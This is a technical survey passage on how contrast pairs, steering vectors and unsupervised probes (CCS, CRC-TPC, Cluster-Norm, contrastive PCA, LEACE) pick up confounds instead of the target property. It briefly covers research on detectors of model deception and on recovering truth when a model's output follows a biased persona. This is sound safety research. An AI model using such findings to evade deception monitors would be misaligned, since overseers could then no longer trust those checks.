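Many researchers build contrast pairs for another purpose. They want to change what a model does by adding a vector to its activations while it writes, and they use pairs to find that vector, known as a steering vector. They know which text in each pair shows the desired behaviour, so, as with the gender word pairs, they can use what the differences have in common. The usual choice is the average:

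v = average of (x+ − x−)

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues popularized this method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They used questions with two options, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. In each pair, one text ends with the letter of the option that shows the behaviour, and the other text ends with the other letter. They argue that because nothing else differs, the average difference isolates the behaviour and cancels the confounds.

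Averaging has roughly the opposite weakness to clustering: it cancels a difference whose sign varies and keeps one that is the same in every pair. Take our example again and subtract the incorrect text from the correct one in every pair. Truth contributes 2 each time. If "Yes" is correct for half of the questions, the label contributes 8 as often as −8 and averages out, as does a sentiment that is independent of truth. But if the correct answer is always the cheerful one, sentiment contributes 4 every time, and the average is

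v = (0, 0, 0, 4, 2)

This vector points 63 degrees away from the truth axis, and adding it to an activation increases the text's cheerfulness twice as much as its truthfulness.

A much weaker imbalance also does damage. If the two texts always have opposite sentiments and the correct one is cheerful in three pairs out of four, sentiment contributes an average of 2, as much as truth. The answer label has a larger effect, so it contributes as much as truth when "Yes" is correct for only five questions out of eight.

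Much of the structure that Panickssery and colleagues saw in their activations came from the answer letter. When they plotted the first two principal components, texts ending in "A" were always separable from texts ending in "B". Separation by behaviour appeared only about a third of the way through the network. For refusing requests, it emerged abruptly between layers 9 and 10 of Llama 2 7B Chat.

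The obvious precaution is to assign the desired behaviour to each letter equally often. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, did this for 40 datasets, balancing "Yes" and "No" in the same way where those were the options. They added each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how quickly the model's preference for the desired option rose with strength. On several datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the desired option for almost half of the questions.

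The size of the steering vector's effect often depended on which letter or word stood for the desired option. Steering worked better when that option was "B" on a dataset about accepting a change of goals, and when it was "A" on one about the model's awareness of what it is. The letter and word explained much of the variation between questions for some datasets, but left most of it unexplained for others.

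Tan and colleagues suspect that vectors with many reversals represent such incidental factors instead of the behaviour. Their results are compatible with that, but balancing should already have removed any constant difference between the letters from the average. The vector could also be a fair average of effects that differ between "A" and "B", or the model could respond to the same vector differently depending on the letter. Whichever explanation is right, balancing the data did not make the effect independent of the answer format. The problem seems to lie largely in the datasets, since those that were hard to steer in Llama 2 7B were mostly hard to steer in Qwen 1.5 14B too (rank correlation 0.77).

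When nobody balances the labels, a steering vector can end up representing little besides the difference between them. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) gave a small Llama model simple logic problems to label "entailment" or "contradiction". The model answered "entailment" every time, so it was right when that was the correct label (if Alice is Bob's friend, Bob is Alice's friend) and wrong when the correct label was "contradiction" (if Alice is married to Bob, Alice is married to herself). Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from the difference between the model's successes and failures. These coincided almost perfectly with the two labels, so the vector contained the label difference too.

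The vector raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on problems the model used to get wrong. But when Yuan and Vlachos added it on problems the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" there as well. Raising the score of that answer directly had much the same effect as the vector on three other reasoning benchmarks. When they used the first principal component instead of the average, accuracy still fell to 44.2%. Their test is easy to run and applies to any steering vector for which there are problems that the model already solves and whose correct answer is the other label.

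Pairs can also differ in their instructions. For example, researchers can build a deception detector by presenting the same true statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared many such detectors. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in how well they worked, while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of statements 2.5%. If every pair isolated deception, the exact wording should matter far less. More likely, each pair also differs in tone, in the role it gives the model or in the type of lie it suggests, and the detector picks up some of these differences.

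### Checking and cleaning the pairs

One possible check is whether the individual pair differences agree with one another. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found across 36 datasets that steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions, as measured by their cosine similarity with the average. Low similarity is therefore a good warning sign that a vector will not work. The check is less useful for finding confounds, because a constant confound makes the differences more alike. In our example, the cosine similarity between a pair difference and the average is 0.24 when only label and truth differ, and rises to 0.49 when the correct answer is also always the cheerful one.

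Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven prompt formats. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. So a vector that steers well may still contain more than the intended behaviour. Comparing vectors from several formats would be one way to see how much of each vector comes from the format.

Researchers can also filter the pairs before using them. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) wanted vectors that make a model choose one word over a related one, such as "bank" over "treasury". Each pair consists of two lists of clues. Both lists contain clues that fit either word, such as "money", and each adds a few that fit only one, such as "teller" or "bonds". GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and about 130 passed the filters. These included filters to remove pairs that gave the word away and pairs whose lists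 differed in length by more than two tokens.

A further filter kept only lists whose two sides a probe trained on labels could tell apart using the model's activations. Passing it shows that the two sides differ, but the difference could be a confound. The remaining filters catch only the problems that Wang and colleagues had thought of. Relying on them gives up part of the original appeal of contrast pairs, which was that they cancel properties nobody had listed.

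One can also try to remove these properties from the steering vector rather than from the texts. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start from texts labelled with one of several concepts and measure how the activations for each concept spread around the overall mean. They look for directions along which activations spread widely for the target concept but not for the others, and keep only the part of the steering vector that lies in those directions. This should remove a property such as topic, which varies within every concept, without anyone having to label it.

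To test this, Xenos and colleagues built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. The ordinary vector then pointed largely toward the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The cleaned vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, close to the 0.583 they got by deleting the known topic direction. This is strong evidence that the method removes the kind of confound they planted. But if a confound varied only among the texts for the target concept, the method would keep it as part of the concept.

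A third option is to accept that the pairs differ in several ways and try to separate the properties afterwards. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues did this in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a set of directions and rebuilds each vector from only a few of them. They trained it on differences between activations from unsafe and safe responses. The average difference was meant to represent unsafe behaviour, but it also included directions related to refusing requests. Removing those directions from the average changed the model's behaviour in a specific way that matched what was removed.

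Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that, under certain conditions, individual properties can be recovered from pairs that differ in several unknown properties. Each property must have its own direction, and for any one property, the pairs in which it stays the same must, taken together, include changes in all the others.

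They measured success by the correlation between the recovered and real properties, where 1 is perfect. With two correlated properties, only one of which changed in each pair, their method scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary activations and 0.77 for a probe trained with labels. On pairs that weren't built to meet the method's conditions, it scored 0.71 for flattery and 0.62 for refusal, while the labelled probe scored 1.00 for flattery and 0.90 for refusal.

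The contrast pairs used to search for truth violate the condition of Joshi and colleagues by design, because truth changes in every pair. An analyst could fix this by adding pairs in which truth stays the same. For example, the analyst could write a cheerful and a gloomy version of the same question and end both with "Yes", without knowing the correct answer. In our example, the difference within such a pair is (0, 0, 0, 4, 0), which lies exactly along the sentiment axis. Removing that axis from the original pair differences would leave truth as the first component, even if the sentiments had always been opposite. This works only for a confound that the analyst has recognised and can vary separately. If the confound's direction were not perpendicular to truth, removing it would also remove some of the truth signal.

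## Properties shared by both members that still take over

In Laurito and colleagues' experiments on film reviews, adding the same irrelevant word to the end of both texts in a contrast pair reduced CRC-TPC's accuracy to 51%. This is puzzling because subtraction should cancel whatever the two texts share. In an earlier set of experiments, words and opinions that both texts shared had also determined the clusters.

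### "Banana" and "Shed"

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) made contrast pairs from IMDB film reviews by ending a prompt about each review's sentiment with "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. They then added a full stop and the same word to both texts, using "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. They took the activation at the last token from layer 30 of Chinchilla, a GPT-type DeepMind model with 80 layers and 70 billion parameters.

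Without the extra word, CRC-TPC, CCS and k-means on the pair differences all recovered the sentiment of the reviews with high accuracy. With it, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing. CRC-TPC and k-means instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews. CCS gave mixed results across 50 random starts, but many of the probes separated the reviews by word with 100% accuracy.

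The activations still contained the correct answer. In a plot of the leading components, the reviews split into "Banana" and "Shed" groups, with a less prominent split by sentiment within each group.

The extra word was not always the strongest feature. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test on DBpedia, a set of short texts whose topic the model has to pick from two options. Chinchilla's first principal component corresponded to the correct option and its second to the extra word, so CRC-TPC and k-means still did well, while CCS sometimes found the correct option and sometimes the word. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was also less affected by the extra word, although some of its CCS probes still separated the words.

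### Alice's opinion

Real datasets rarely contain a stray word like "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues tried a more natural prompt. It introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. They followed each review with either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. One text in each pair then ended with "I think it is positive" and the other with "I think it is negative".

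All three methods now predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and the original T5. The instruction-trained T5's clusters showed the same pattern only after several repetitions, such as "She says it's clearly positive". The problem appeared at every layer of Chinchilla tested.

In a third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the text to be classified. Each DBpedia prompt began with a few solved examples, in which Alice chose the right topic unless it was "company". The prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided that answer. Half of the texts to classify were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's likely wrong answer on these texts, although they did well on other topics. CRC-TPC and k-means remained accurate on companies, but the plot of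 the leading components showed four clusters, so either method could have split the data by Alice's likely answer.

This third result varied between models. The probes were accurate throughout with the instruction-trained T5, but with the original T5 they mostly separated companies from everything else, whether or not the prompt gave Alice her bias.

Farquhar and colleagues expect such problems to persist, because a capable model can represent what many different people believe, and one person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. But they also give a simpler explanation for the second experiment, that the model may only represent whether the two label words in the text match. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the words match in the text ending in "positive" and differ in the text ending in "negative". If she thinks it is negative, the reverse holds. A direction that represents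 matching words would therefore divide the pairs exactly by Alice's opinion, even if the model did not represent what she believes.

Having Alice say that she loved or hated the film, without using either label word, might separate the two explanations. The company experiment already rules out simple word matching, because Alice has not yet answered when the final label appears. In that experiment, however, only CCS was misled, and only about half the time.

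### What subtraction leaves behind

To see why a shared property can survive, split each pair into its average a and half its difference b:

x+ = a + b
x− = a − b

Subtracting cancels everything in a and leaves 2b, where b is the effect of the answer label on this particular question. Centring then removes the average of b over all questions, leaving only the variation in the label's effect from one question to another.

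Pair differences vary with truth, but also with any property of the question that changes the label's effect on the activations. If a model represents "Yes" slightly differently after a question about geography than after one about cooking, the pair differences will contain information about topic.

Laurito and colleagues explain the "Banana" result by supposing that the model has a direction for the combination of the extra word and the label, as well as a direction for each. A direction for a combination is called an interaction feature. If each property has the value +1 or −1, the combination is their product, which is +1 when the values match and −1 when they differ. It therefore encodes the exclusive or (XOR) of the two properties.

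We can add an interaction feature to the 32-text example by giving the product of topic and label its own axis, with a size of 1.5:

x = (5 × topic, 4 × label, 3 × length, 2 × sentiment, 1 × truth, 1.5 × topic × label)

For a geography question, the new coordinate is 1.5 in the text that ends in "Yes" and −1.5 in the text that ends in "No", a difference of 3. For a cooking question, the signs are reversed and the difference is −3. Half of the questions are about geography, so the coordinate averages zero in both the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts, and centring leaves it unchanged. After centring and subtracting, only two coordinates vary.

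| Question | Truth | Topic-by-label |
|---|---|---|
| Geography, "Yes" is correct | 2 | 3 |
| Geography, "No" is correct | −2 | 3 |
| Cooking, "Yes" is correct | 2 | −3 |
| Cooking, "No" is correct | −2 | −3 |
| Variance | 4 | 9 |

PCA returns the topic-by-label axis, and k-means splits the questions the same way, with geography in one group and cooking in the other. The split agrees with the truth half the time. The "Banana" result has the same structure, with the extra word in place of topic and "positive" and "negative" in place of "Yes" and "No".

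Even a small interaction between topic and label can take over. It accounts for less than 4% of the variance in the original activations, compared with about 44% for topic alone. But subtraction cancels topic and centring removes the label, leaving only the interaction and truth. If the interaction's size is greater than 1, the clusters follow it instead of truth.

Methods that look for properties that reverse within a pair do not help, because the interaction always reverses. The interaction gets 4.5 and truth gets 2 on Schouten and Bloem's subtracted score, and the two are equal on their divided score. CCS also favours the larger of two properties that always reverse, so picking the random start with the lowest loss would tend to select the wrong probe.

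Removing every direction that combines the label with another property would remove the target, truth, along with the confounds, because truth is itself such a combination. Whether an attached answer is correct depends on both the label and the correct answer, just as topic-by-label depends on both the label and the topic. In the film reviews, "positive" is correct when the review is favourable and incorrect when it is hostile, so truth is the product of sentiment and label.

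An interaction can also lie along the topic axis instead of having its own axis. Suppose geography and cooking texts lie at 6.5 and −6.5 on the topic axis when they end in "Yes", and at 3.5 and −3.5 when they end in "No". Subtraction again leaves 3 for geography and −3 for cooking, so CRC-TPC would still split by topic. But the two texts in each pair lie on the same side of zero, so a CCS probe along this axis would be inconsistent and have a high loss. The CCS probes that separated "Banana" from "Shed" therefore suggest that Chinchilla had a direction along which the two texts in each pair lay on opposite sides of zero.

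### Do models represent arbitrary combinations?

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, found support for the idea that models represent features such as whether a text combines "positive" with "Banana". He had set out to disprove the idea because he thought it very unlikely. It may seem strange for a model to represent such a feature, since it helps little in predicting what comes next.

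Marks took statements about cities and their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. He then trained linear probes on labelled activations from layer 14 of Llama 2 13B. One probe had to detect whether a statement either began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. There is no obvious reason for a model to keep track of this. A probe can get 75% without any interaction feature by detecting whether at least one of the two holds, which is correct in three of the four cases. Marks's probes were perfect or nearly perfect on this and every other combination he tried, including "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

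In another version, he split the statements into plain and negated ones and subtracted each group's mean from its members. This stopped a linear probe from detecting "not", just as centring removes the answer label. But a linear probe could still detect the combination of "Alice:" and "not", as expected from the worked example.

The presence of "not" appeared along the first principal component and the speaker's name along the third, but their combination was much less salient and only began to appear at about the sixth.

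This difference in salience helps explain why probes trained with labels often work on new kinds of text. Suppose we train a probe to detect topic using only the "Yes" texts in our example. In those texts, topic and topic-by-label always have the same sign, so the probe may put weight on both axes in proportion to their sizes, 5 and 1.5. A geography text that ends in "Yes" then scores 5² + 1.5² = 27.25, and one that ends in "No" scores 5² − 1.5² = 22.75, still clearly positive. If the interaction were as large as topic, the second score would be zero and the probe could not detect topic in the "No" texts. A small interaction therefore does little harm to this probe, but it can still determine the clusters after centring and subtraction have removed everything larger.

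Several explanations came up in the discussion of Marks's post. One was that combinations are useful, because a model with directions for two properties and their XOR can compute any logical function of the two with a linear step. Early layers might compute many combinations in case later layers need them. Another explanation was interference, meaning that a model may compute each property slightly differently when the other is present. In our example, the step from "No" to "Yes" points about 21 degrees to one side of the label axis for geography and 21 degrees to the other side for cooking. This can happen even if no part of the network is devoted to representing the combination.

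Marks leaned towards a third explanation, in which the model computes many useful features that happen to correlate with the combination, and a probe adds up their weak signals. To test whether the combination arises by chance in any large network, he shuffled Llama's weights. Probes could still detect "Alice:" and "not", but they no longer exceeded 75% accuracy on the combination, which suggests that training matters. However, a commenter found that XORs could become readable even in small networks with random weights, provided the input contained some redundancy.

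Marks's result also did not hold in a preliminary test by another commenter, who used a different model and Amazon reviews. The commenter got over 90% for the speaker's name and for sentiment but at most 75% for their combination, which is the most a probe can reach without an interaction feature.

A proof in the same discussion shows that a linear probe can read the XOR of every subset of n independent yes-no properties only if the activations have at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 24 properties. A model with thousands of features can therefore make only a small share of their combinations readable by a linear probe, perhaps mainly pairs of the most prominent features. These features are likely to include answer labels and words at the very end of a text.

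Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, showed how XORs could arise as a by-product. He trained a small network on 100 yes-no inputs, only three of which were "on" at a time, to compute for every pair of inputs whether both were on. Every neuron responded to every input with one of two weights, one positive and one negative, so no pair had its own separate neurons. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, according to the sign of each input's weight. Adding and subtracting the outputs of the four classes in the right proportions shows whether both inputs are on, and different proportions give their XOR, which the network was never trained to compute.

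Reading out the XOR took a weight vector with about 2.4 times the norm of the one for a single input. Training a labelled probe usually penalises large weights, so Newgas expects such probes to favour the single input. This fits the low salience that Marks observed, but a network this small and artificial can show only that the mechanism is possible.

A probe may also detect a combination that the model cannot easily use. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes features that are only linearly separable from features that a linear readout can recover to within a small error. The margin separating features of the first kind may be too thin for the next layer to reliably compute anything from them, but these features can still affect the clusters.

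The clearest measurement of an interaction in several language models involves truth itself. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used plain and negated statements on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and animals. They approximated the activation of each statement as

activation ≈ topic mean + τ × t_G + τ × p × t_P

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G represents truth in general. The direction t_P represents truth combined with negation, so it points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

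Bürger and colleagues found both directions using labels, then tested them on held-out topics. In Llama 3 8B, t_G separated true from false with an AUROC close to 1 for both plain and negated statements. The AUROC of t_P was close to 1 for plain statements but close to 0 for negated ones, meaning it ranked the negated ones in almost exactly the wrong order. Two similar directions appeared in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models. A probe trained only on plain statements learns a mixture of t_G and t_P, which explains why such probes often fail on negated statements.

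The combination of truth and negation has a natural meaning, so this result is not evidence that models represent arbitrary combinations. For statements about cities, the combination is the association between city and country, which Schouten and Bloem found as a separate direction. One could equally call this association the basic property and truth the combination, since each is the product of the other and negation. The mathematics alone does not determine which of the three properties is the interaction.

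### Cluster-Norm

If all the questions in the worked example were about geography, the topic-by-label coordinate would be 1.5 in every "Yes" text and −1.5 in every "No" text. It would then be part of the constant difference between the labels, and centring would remove it. This suggests centring separately within each topic. Laurito and colleagues turned the idea into a method called Cluster-Norm, which doesn't require anyone to know what the topics are:

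1. Average the two activations in each pair.
2. Cluster the averages.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the x+ activations from each x+ and the mean of the x− activations from each x−, then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in that group.
4. Subtract x− from x+ as usual, and apply CRC-TPC or CCS.

The first step, averaging the two members of each pair, is meant to protect truth. In our example, averaging cancels label, truth and topic-by-label, because all three change sign within a pair. Only topic, length and sentiment remain, so clusters can form around these shared properties but not around truth. Clusters tend to follow the most salient property, and the method uses this tendency to find what to remove.

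Clustering the averages into two groups separates geography from cooking. Centring within each group removes the topic-by-label coordinate, and truth is again the only property that varies in the pair differences. (We can ignore the division by standard deviations here.)

A shared property that does not shape the clusters is still a problem. If the interaction were between sentiment and label, two clusters based on topic would each contain equal numbers of cheerful and gloomy questions, and centring would leave the interaction in place. Laurito and colleagues used HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that determines the number of clusters, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how many shared properties matter. But the algorithm can detect a property only if it is prominent enough in the averages.

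Cluster-Norm also doesn't remove combinations of a shared property with truth. Suppose we replace the topic-by-label coordinate with 1.5 × topic × truth. For geography questions, the pair difference is 3 when "Yes" is correct and −3 when "No" is correct, and for cooking questions the signs are reversed. The mean within each topic is therefore zero, so centring by topic changes nothing. The coordinate's variance is 9, compared with 4 for the truth coordinate, so PCA groups geography questions whose correct answer is "Yes" with cooking questions whose correct answer is "No", and the split agrees with truth half the time.

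Alice's implied opinion about companies is a combination of this kind. Her answers would match the truth on every topic except companies, where they would be the opposite. Even if the averages clustered neatly into companies and everything else, Cluster-Norm would leave the direction for Alice's answers intact. The combination of truth and negation that Bürger and colleagues measured has the same form.

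Running CRC-TPC separately on each cluster would avoid this problem in our example, because truth and topic-by-truth agree within geography and are exactly opposed within cooking. But someone would then have to determine which group contains the "Yes" questions separately for each cluster, instead of once overall.

The method can also erase the target. In a balanced sample where "Yes" is correct for every geography question and "No" for every cooking question, ordinary centring leaves truth with a variance of 4, but centring by topic removes it completely. Each topic has only one correct answer, so centring by topic fails for the same reason that ordinary centring fails on a sample in which "Yes" is always correct. Small clusters can have this problem by chance. Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters of as few as five pairs, and five random pairs from a balanced sample all have the same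 correct answer one time in 16.

Film reviews are a risky case because both texts in a pair share the review's sentiment, so it remains in the average, and it also determines which label is correct. If the averages clustered by sentiment, "positive" would be correct throughout one cluster and "negative" throughout the other. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the averages contain no information about the target. They think this assumption holds in practice but needs further study. The method worked fairly well on film reviews, so their clusters probably did not follow sentiment closely.

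### Testing the repair

Laurito and colleagues repeated Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with six smaller open models. They used 70% of the data to find a direction and the rest to test it. They applied Cluster-Norm only to the 70%, since a useful direction should also work on new texts that belong to none of the clusters. The table shows the average accuracy on sentiment with Mistral 7B after they added one of two random words, or Alice's stated opinion, to both texts in each pair.

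| Added to both texts | Method | Ordinary centring | Cluster-Norm | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CRC-TPC | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CRC-TPC | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |

The random-word results support the interaction account. Centring within clusters recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the first principal component now separated the pairs by sentiment instead of by word. The improvement also appeared in most of the other models and layers, but accuracy was still at least 13 points below that of the labelled probe.

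The results for Alice's opinion are harder to interpret. CRC-TPC's accuracy on sentiment was 68%. It would have been about 50% if the method had split the reviews by her opinion, so her opinion was not simply the first component. Cluster-Norm therefore had little to correct, and it did not remove whatever kept CRC-TPC below the labelled probe's 85%.

Cluster-Norm improved CCS by 21 points, which Laurito and colleagues attribute to the removal of Alice's opinion. But they also report that only a few of the original CCS probes had tracked her opinion, even though most were close to chance on sentiment. Most of those probes must have tracked something else, and Cluster-Norm may have helped by removing it. In other models, her opinion did often distract the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had found. Cluster-Norm generally improved the probes, but it made them worse on Phi-2,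 a small model from Microsoft.

The company experiment did not replicate. With ordinary centring, most CCS probes were accurate on companies even when the prompt described Alice's bias. None consistently reproduced her wrong answers, and CRC-TPC scored 100%, so Cluster-Norm had no failure to fix.

The bias did affect what the models wrote. When Laurito and colleagues let Mistral 7B choose Alice's answer, it chose the correct topic for 96% of the company texts without the bias and 39% with it. For Llama 3 8B, the figure fell from 97% to 17%. So at least in Mistral, the methods recovered the correct topic from the activations even when the model's output usually followed Alice. Burns and colleagues had hoped contrast pairs could do this.

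Laurito and colleagues think the results most likely differ because Chinchilla has about ten times as many parameters as Mistral 7B and may represent Alice's answers more distinctly. If so, the problem could be worse in larger models. But the two models also differ in training data and design, and one comparison cannot separate these factors.

### Shared properties in more realistic data

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to test a wider range of methods, including CCS, CRC-TPC, prompting without probes, and probes trained on easier questions. In one test, the task was to classify solutions to school maths problems as correct or incorrect. The researchers altered a random half of the solutions in one of three ways, making the same change to both texts in a pair. When they added a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with the solution, the accuracy of most methods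 fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with added punctuation marks, and within 2 points with a changed tense. The researchers suggest that agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, although they did not measure the salience of each separately.

Two other tests used properties that were already in the data. The first used the set of political statements in which stance is uncorrelated with accuracy. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, the answers from nearly every method matched the statement's political stance better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many principal components instead of relying on the first. The second test used comments from a news site. Nearly every method tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt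 asked about explicitness.

Interactions with the answer label cannot fully explain these failures, because the failures also occurred in methods that only prompt the model and never subtract activations. The model may partly be answering a different question from the one in the prompt.

In another test, similar to the worked example, Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B on a mix of maths solutions and political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident answers on the maths and uncertain ones on the politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, attributes the very poor results of some unsupervised methods to their separating maths from politics, even though both texts in every pair had the same subject matter.

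They give a similar explanation for the safe and malicious computer commands, on which unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced training data. They attribute this partly to the length of the answers, another property that both texts in a pair share. They also tried Cluster-Norm on some of their datasets, and the results did not change their conclusions.

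## Pointing an analysis at a chosen property without contrast pairs

Contrast pairs are easy to write for yes-no questions but much harder to make from existing texts. Someone who wants to sort 2,000 film reviews by sentiment would have to rewrite each one with the opposite sentiment, and each pair would probably differ in other ways too. Other methods leave the texts unchanged, but the researcher has to supply something extra, such as a second sample of texts, labels for a confound, or a description of the target property.

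### A background sample

Contrastive PCA compares the sample of interest with a background sample, which should vary in the confounds but not in the target. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, look for directions that have high variance in the main sample and low variance in the background. If S_main and S_back are the two covariance matrices, the task is to

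maximise uᵀS_main u − α × uᵀS_back u subject to uᵀu = 1

The solution is the top eigenvector of S_main − αS_back, where α sets how heavily background variance counts against a direction. When α is zero, the method is ordinary PCA.

In one test, Abid and colleagues used protein measurements from mice that had received shock therapy, some of which had Down syndrome. The method did not have this information. The first two ordinary principal components did not separate these mice from the others, perhaps because age and sex caused more variation. When the researchers used mice that had not received shocks as the background, two groups appeared, one consisting mostly of mice with Down syndrome. The samples were small. An earlier version of the paper, *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Abid, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), lists 270 measurements in the main sample and 135 in the background,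 each covering 77 proteins.

For the 32-text example, a suitable background would be a set of statements the researcher knows to be true, with the same mix of topics, answer labels, lengths and sentiments. The table shows each property's score for several values of α.

| Property | Variance in main sample | Variance in background | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.9 | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
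| Topic | 25 | 25 | 25 | 2.5 | 0 | −25 |
| Answer label | 16 | 16 | 16 | 1.6 | 0 | −16 |
| Length | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0 | −9 |
| Sentiment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 | −4 |
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Truth comes first once α exceeds 0.96. But if all the background statements were cheerful, sentiment would score 4 at every α and truth could never come first. The method promotes any property that varies in the main sample but not in the background, whether or not it is the target. For film reviews, the background might be plot summaries of the same films, which vary in genre and length but not in opinion. But reviews also vary in how often the critic says "I", a word that rarely appears in plot summaries, so that property could come first instead of opinion.

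The background sample doesn't have to match the confounds exactly. Abid and colleagues placed handwritten zeros and ones over photographs of grass, and contrastive PCA separated the two digits whether the background sample contained other photographs of grass or photographs of the sky.

The choice of α is a bigger problem. Abid and colleagues run the method with 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000, group the values that give similar directions, and show the user one scatter plot per group. The user then has to choose the right one. De Oliveira, Garg and colleagues tried this with photographs of faces in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* (2025). The main sample contained happy and angry faces, and the background contained neutral faces of the same people. With α = 0.2, the faces formed two clean clusters, which turned out to reflect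 skin colour. With α = 1.7, happy faces separated from angry ones, but less cleanly, so someone without labels would probably have chosen the first plot.

Sampling error explains why α = 1 does not always work. Suppose topic in our example followed a bell curve with a variance of 25, and each sample contained 1,000 texts. The two estimates of this variance would differ by chance, and the standard deviation of that difference would be about 1.6, which is more than the variance of truth. A larger α offsets the error, but the right value depends on the data. In one of de Oliveira and colleagues' simulations, an α of 2.6 gave the correct directions, while 2.2 and 3.0 did not.

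Their solution is to divide by the variance:

uᵀ(S_main − S_back)u / uᵀ(S_main + S_back)u

This needs no α, because directions with more variance, which have larger sampling errors, also have a larger denominator. In the table above, truth scores 1 and everything else scores 0. A version that divides by the background variance alone separated the happy faces from the angry ones. But the size of a property no longer matters, so a trivial quirk that varies only in the main sample would also score 1. With fewer texts than dimensions, some directions have no variance, and the method has to exclude them before dividing.

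(Schouten and Bloem's two scores for contrast pairs have these same two forms. The pair differences act as the main sample and the individual texts as the background.)

### Labels for the confound

Researchers often know what the confound is, and it may be recorded in the data. For example, a collection that combines newspaper articles with court rulings usually lists the source of each text. Concept erasure uses such labels to remove the confound from the activations before clustering.

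The most widely used version is LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can tell two groups of activations apart better than by guessing, as measured by any standard (convex) training loss, if the groups have the same average, whereas some linear classifier can if the averages differ. LEACE therefore erases a property by making the averages equal, while changing the activations as little as possible.

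Let δ be the difference between the two groups' average activations, m the overall average and S the covariance matrix. For a yes-no property, the formula comes to

r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀS⁻¹(x − m)] / [δᵀS⁻¹δ]

The fraction estimates how strongly x shows the property, giving less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. The formula then subtracts that multiple of δ. In the 32-text example, erasing topic sets the topic coordinate to zero and changes nothing else. The answer label then has the greatest variance, so a researcher looking for truth would also need labels for it, for length and for sentiment.

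In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) tested LEACE on clustering. They combined summaries of US congressional bills, executive orders and newspaper articles, all labeled with one of 21 policy areas, such as education. They embedded the texts with ten models, ran k-means with 21 clusters, and measured purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common policy area in their cluster. The table gives purity for two of the models before and after they used LEACE to erase information about the source from the embeddings.

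| Sources combined | MiniLM before | MiniLM after | E5-small before | E5-small after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers | 35% | 51% | 26% | 41% |
| Orders and newspapers | 33% | 46% | 29% | 29% |
| Bills and orders | 39% | 45% | 32% | 42% |
| All three | 27% | 41% | 24% | 36% |

After erasure, purity rose for every model and combination, though sometimes only slightly. It reached only around 50% at best, so the source was not the only obstacle to recovering the policy areas.

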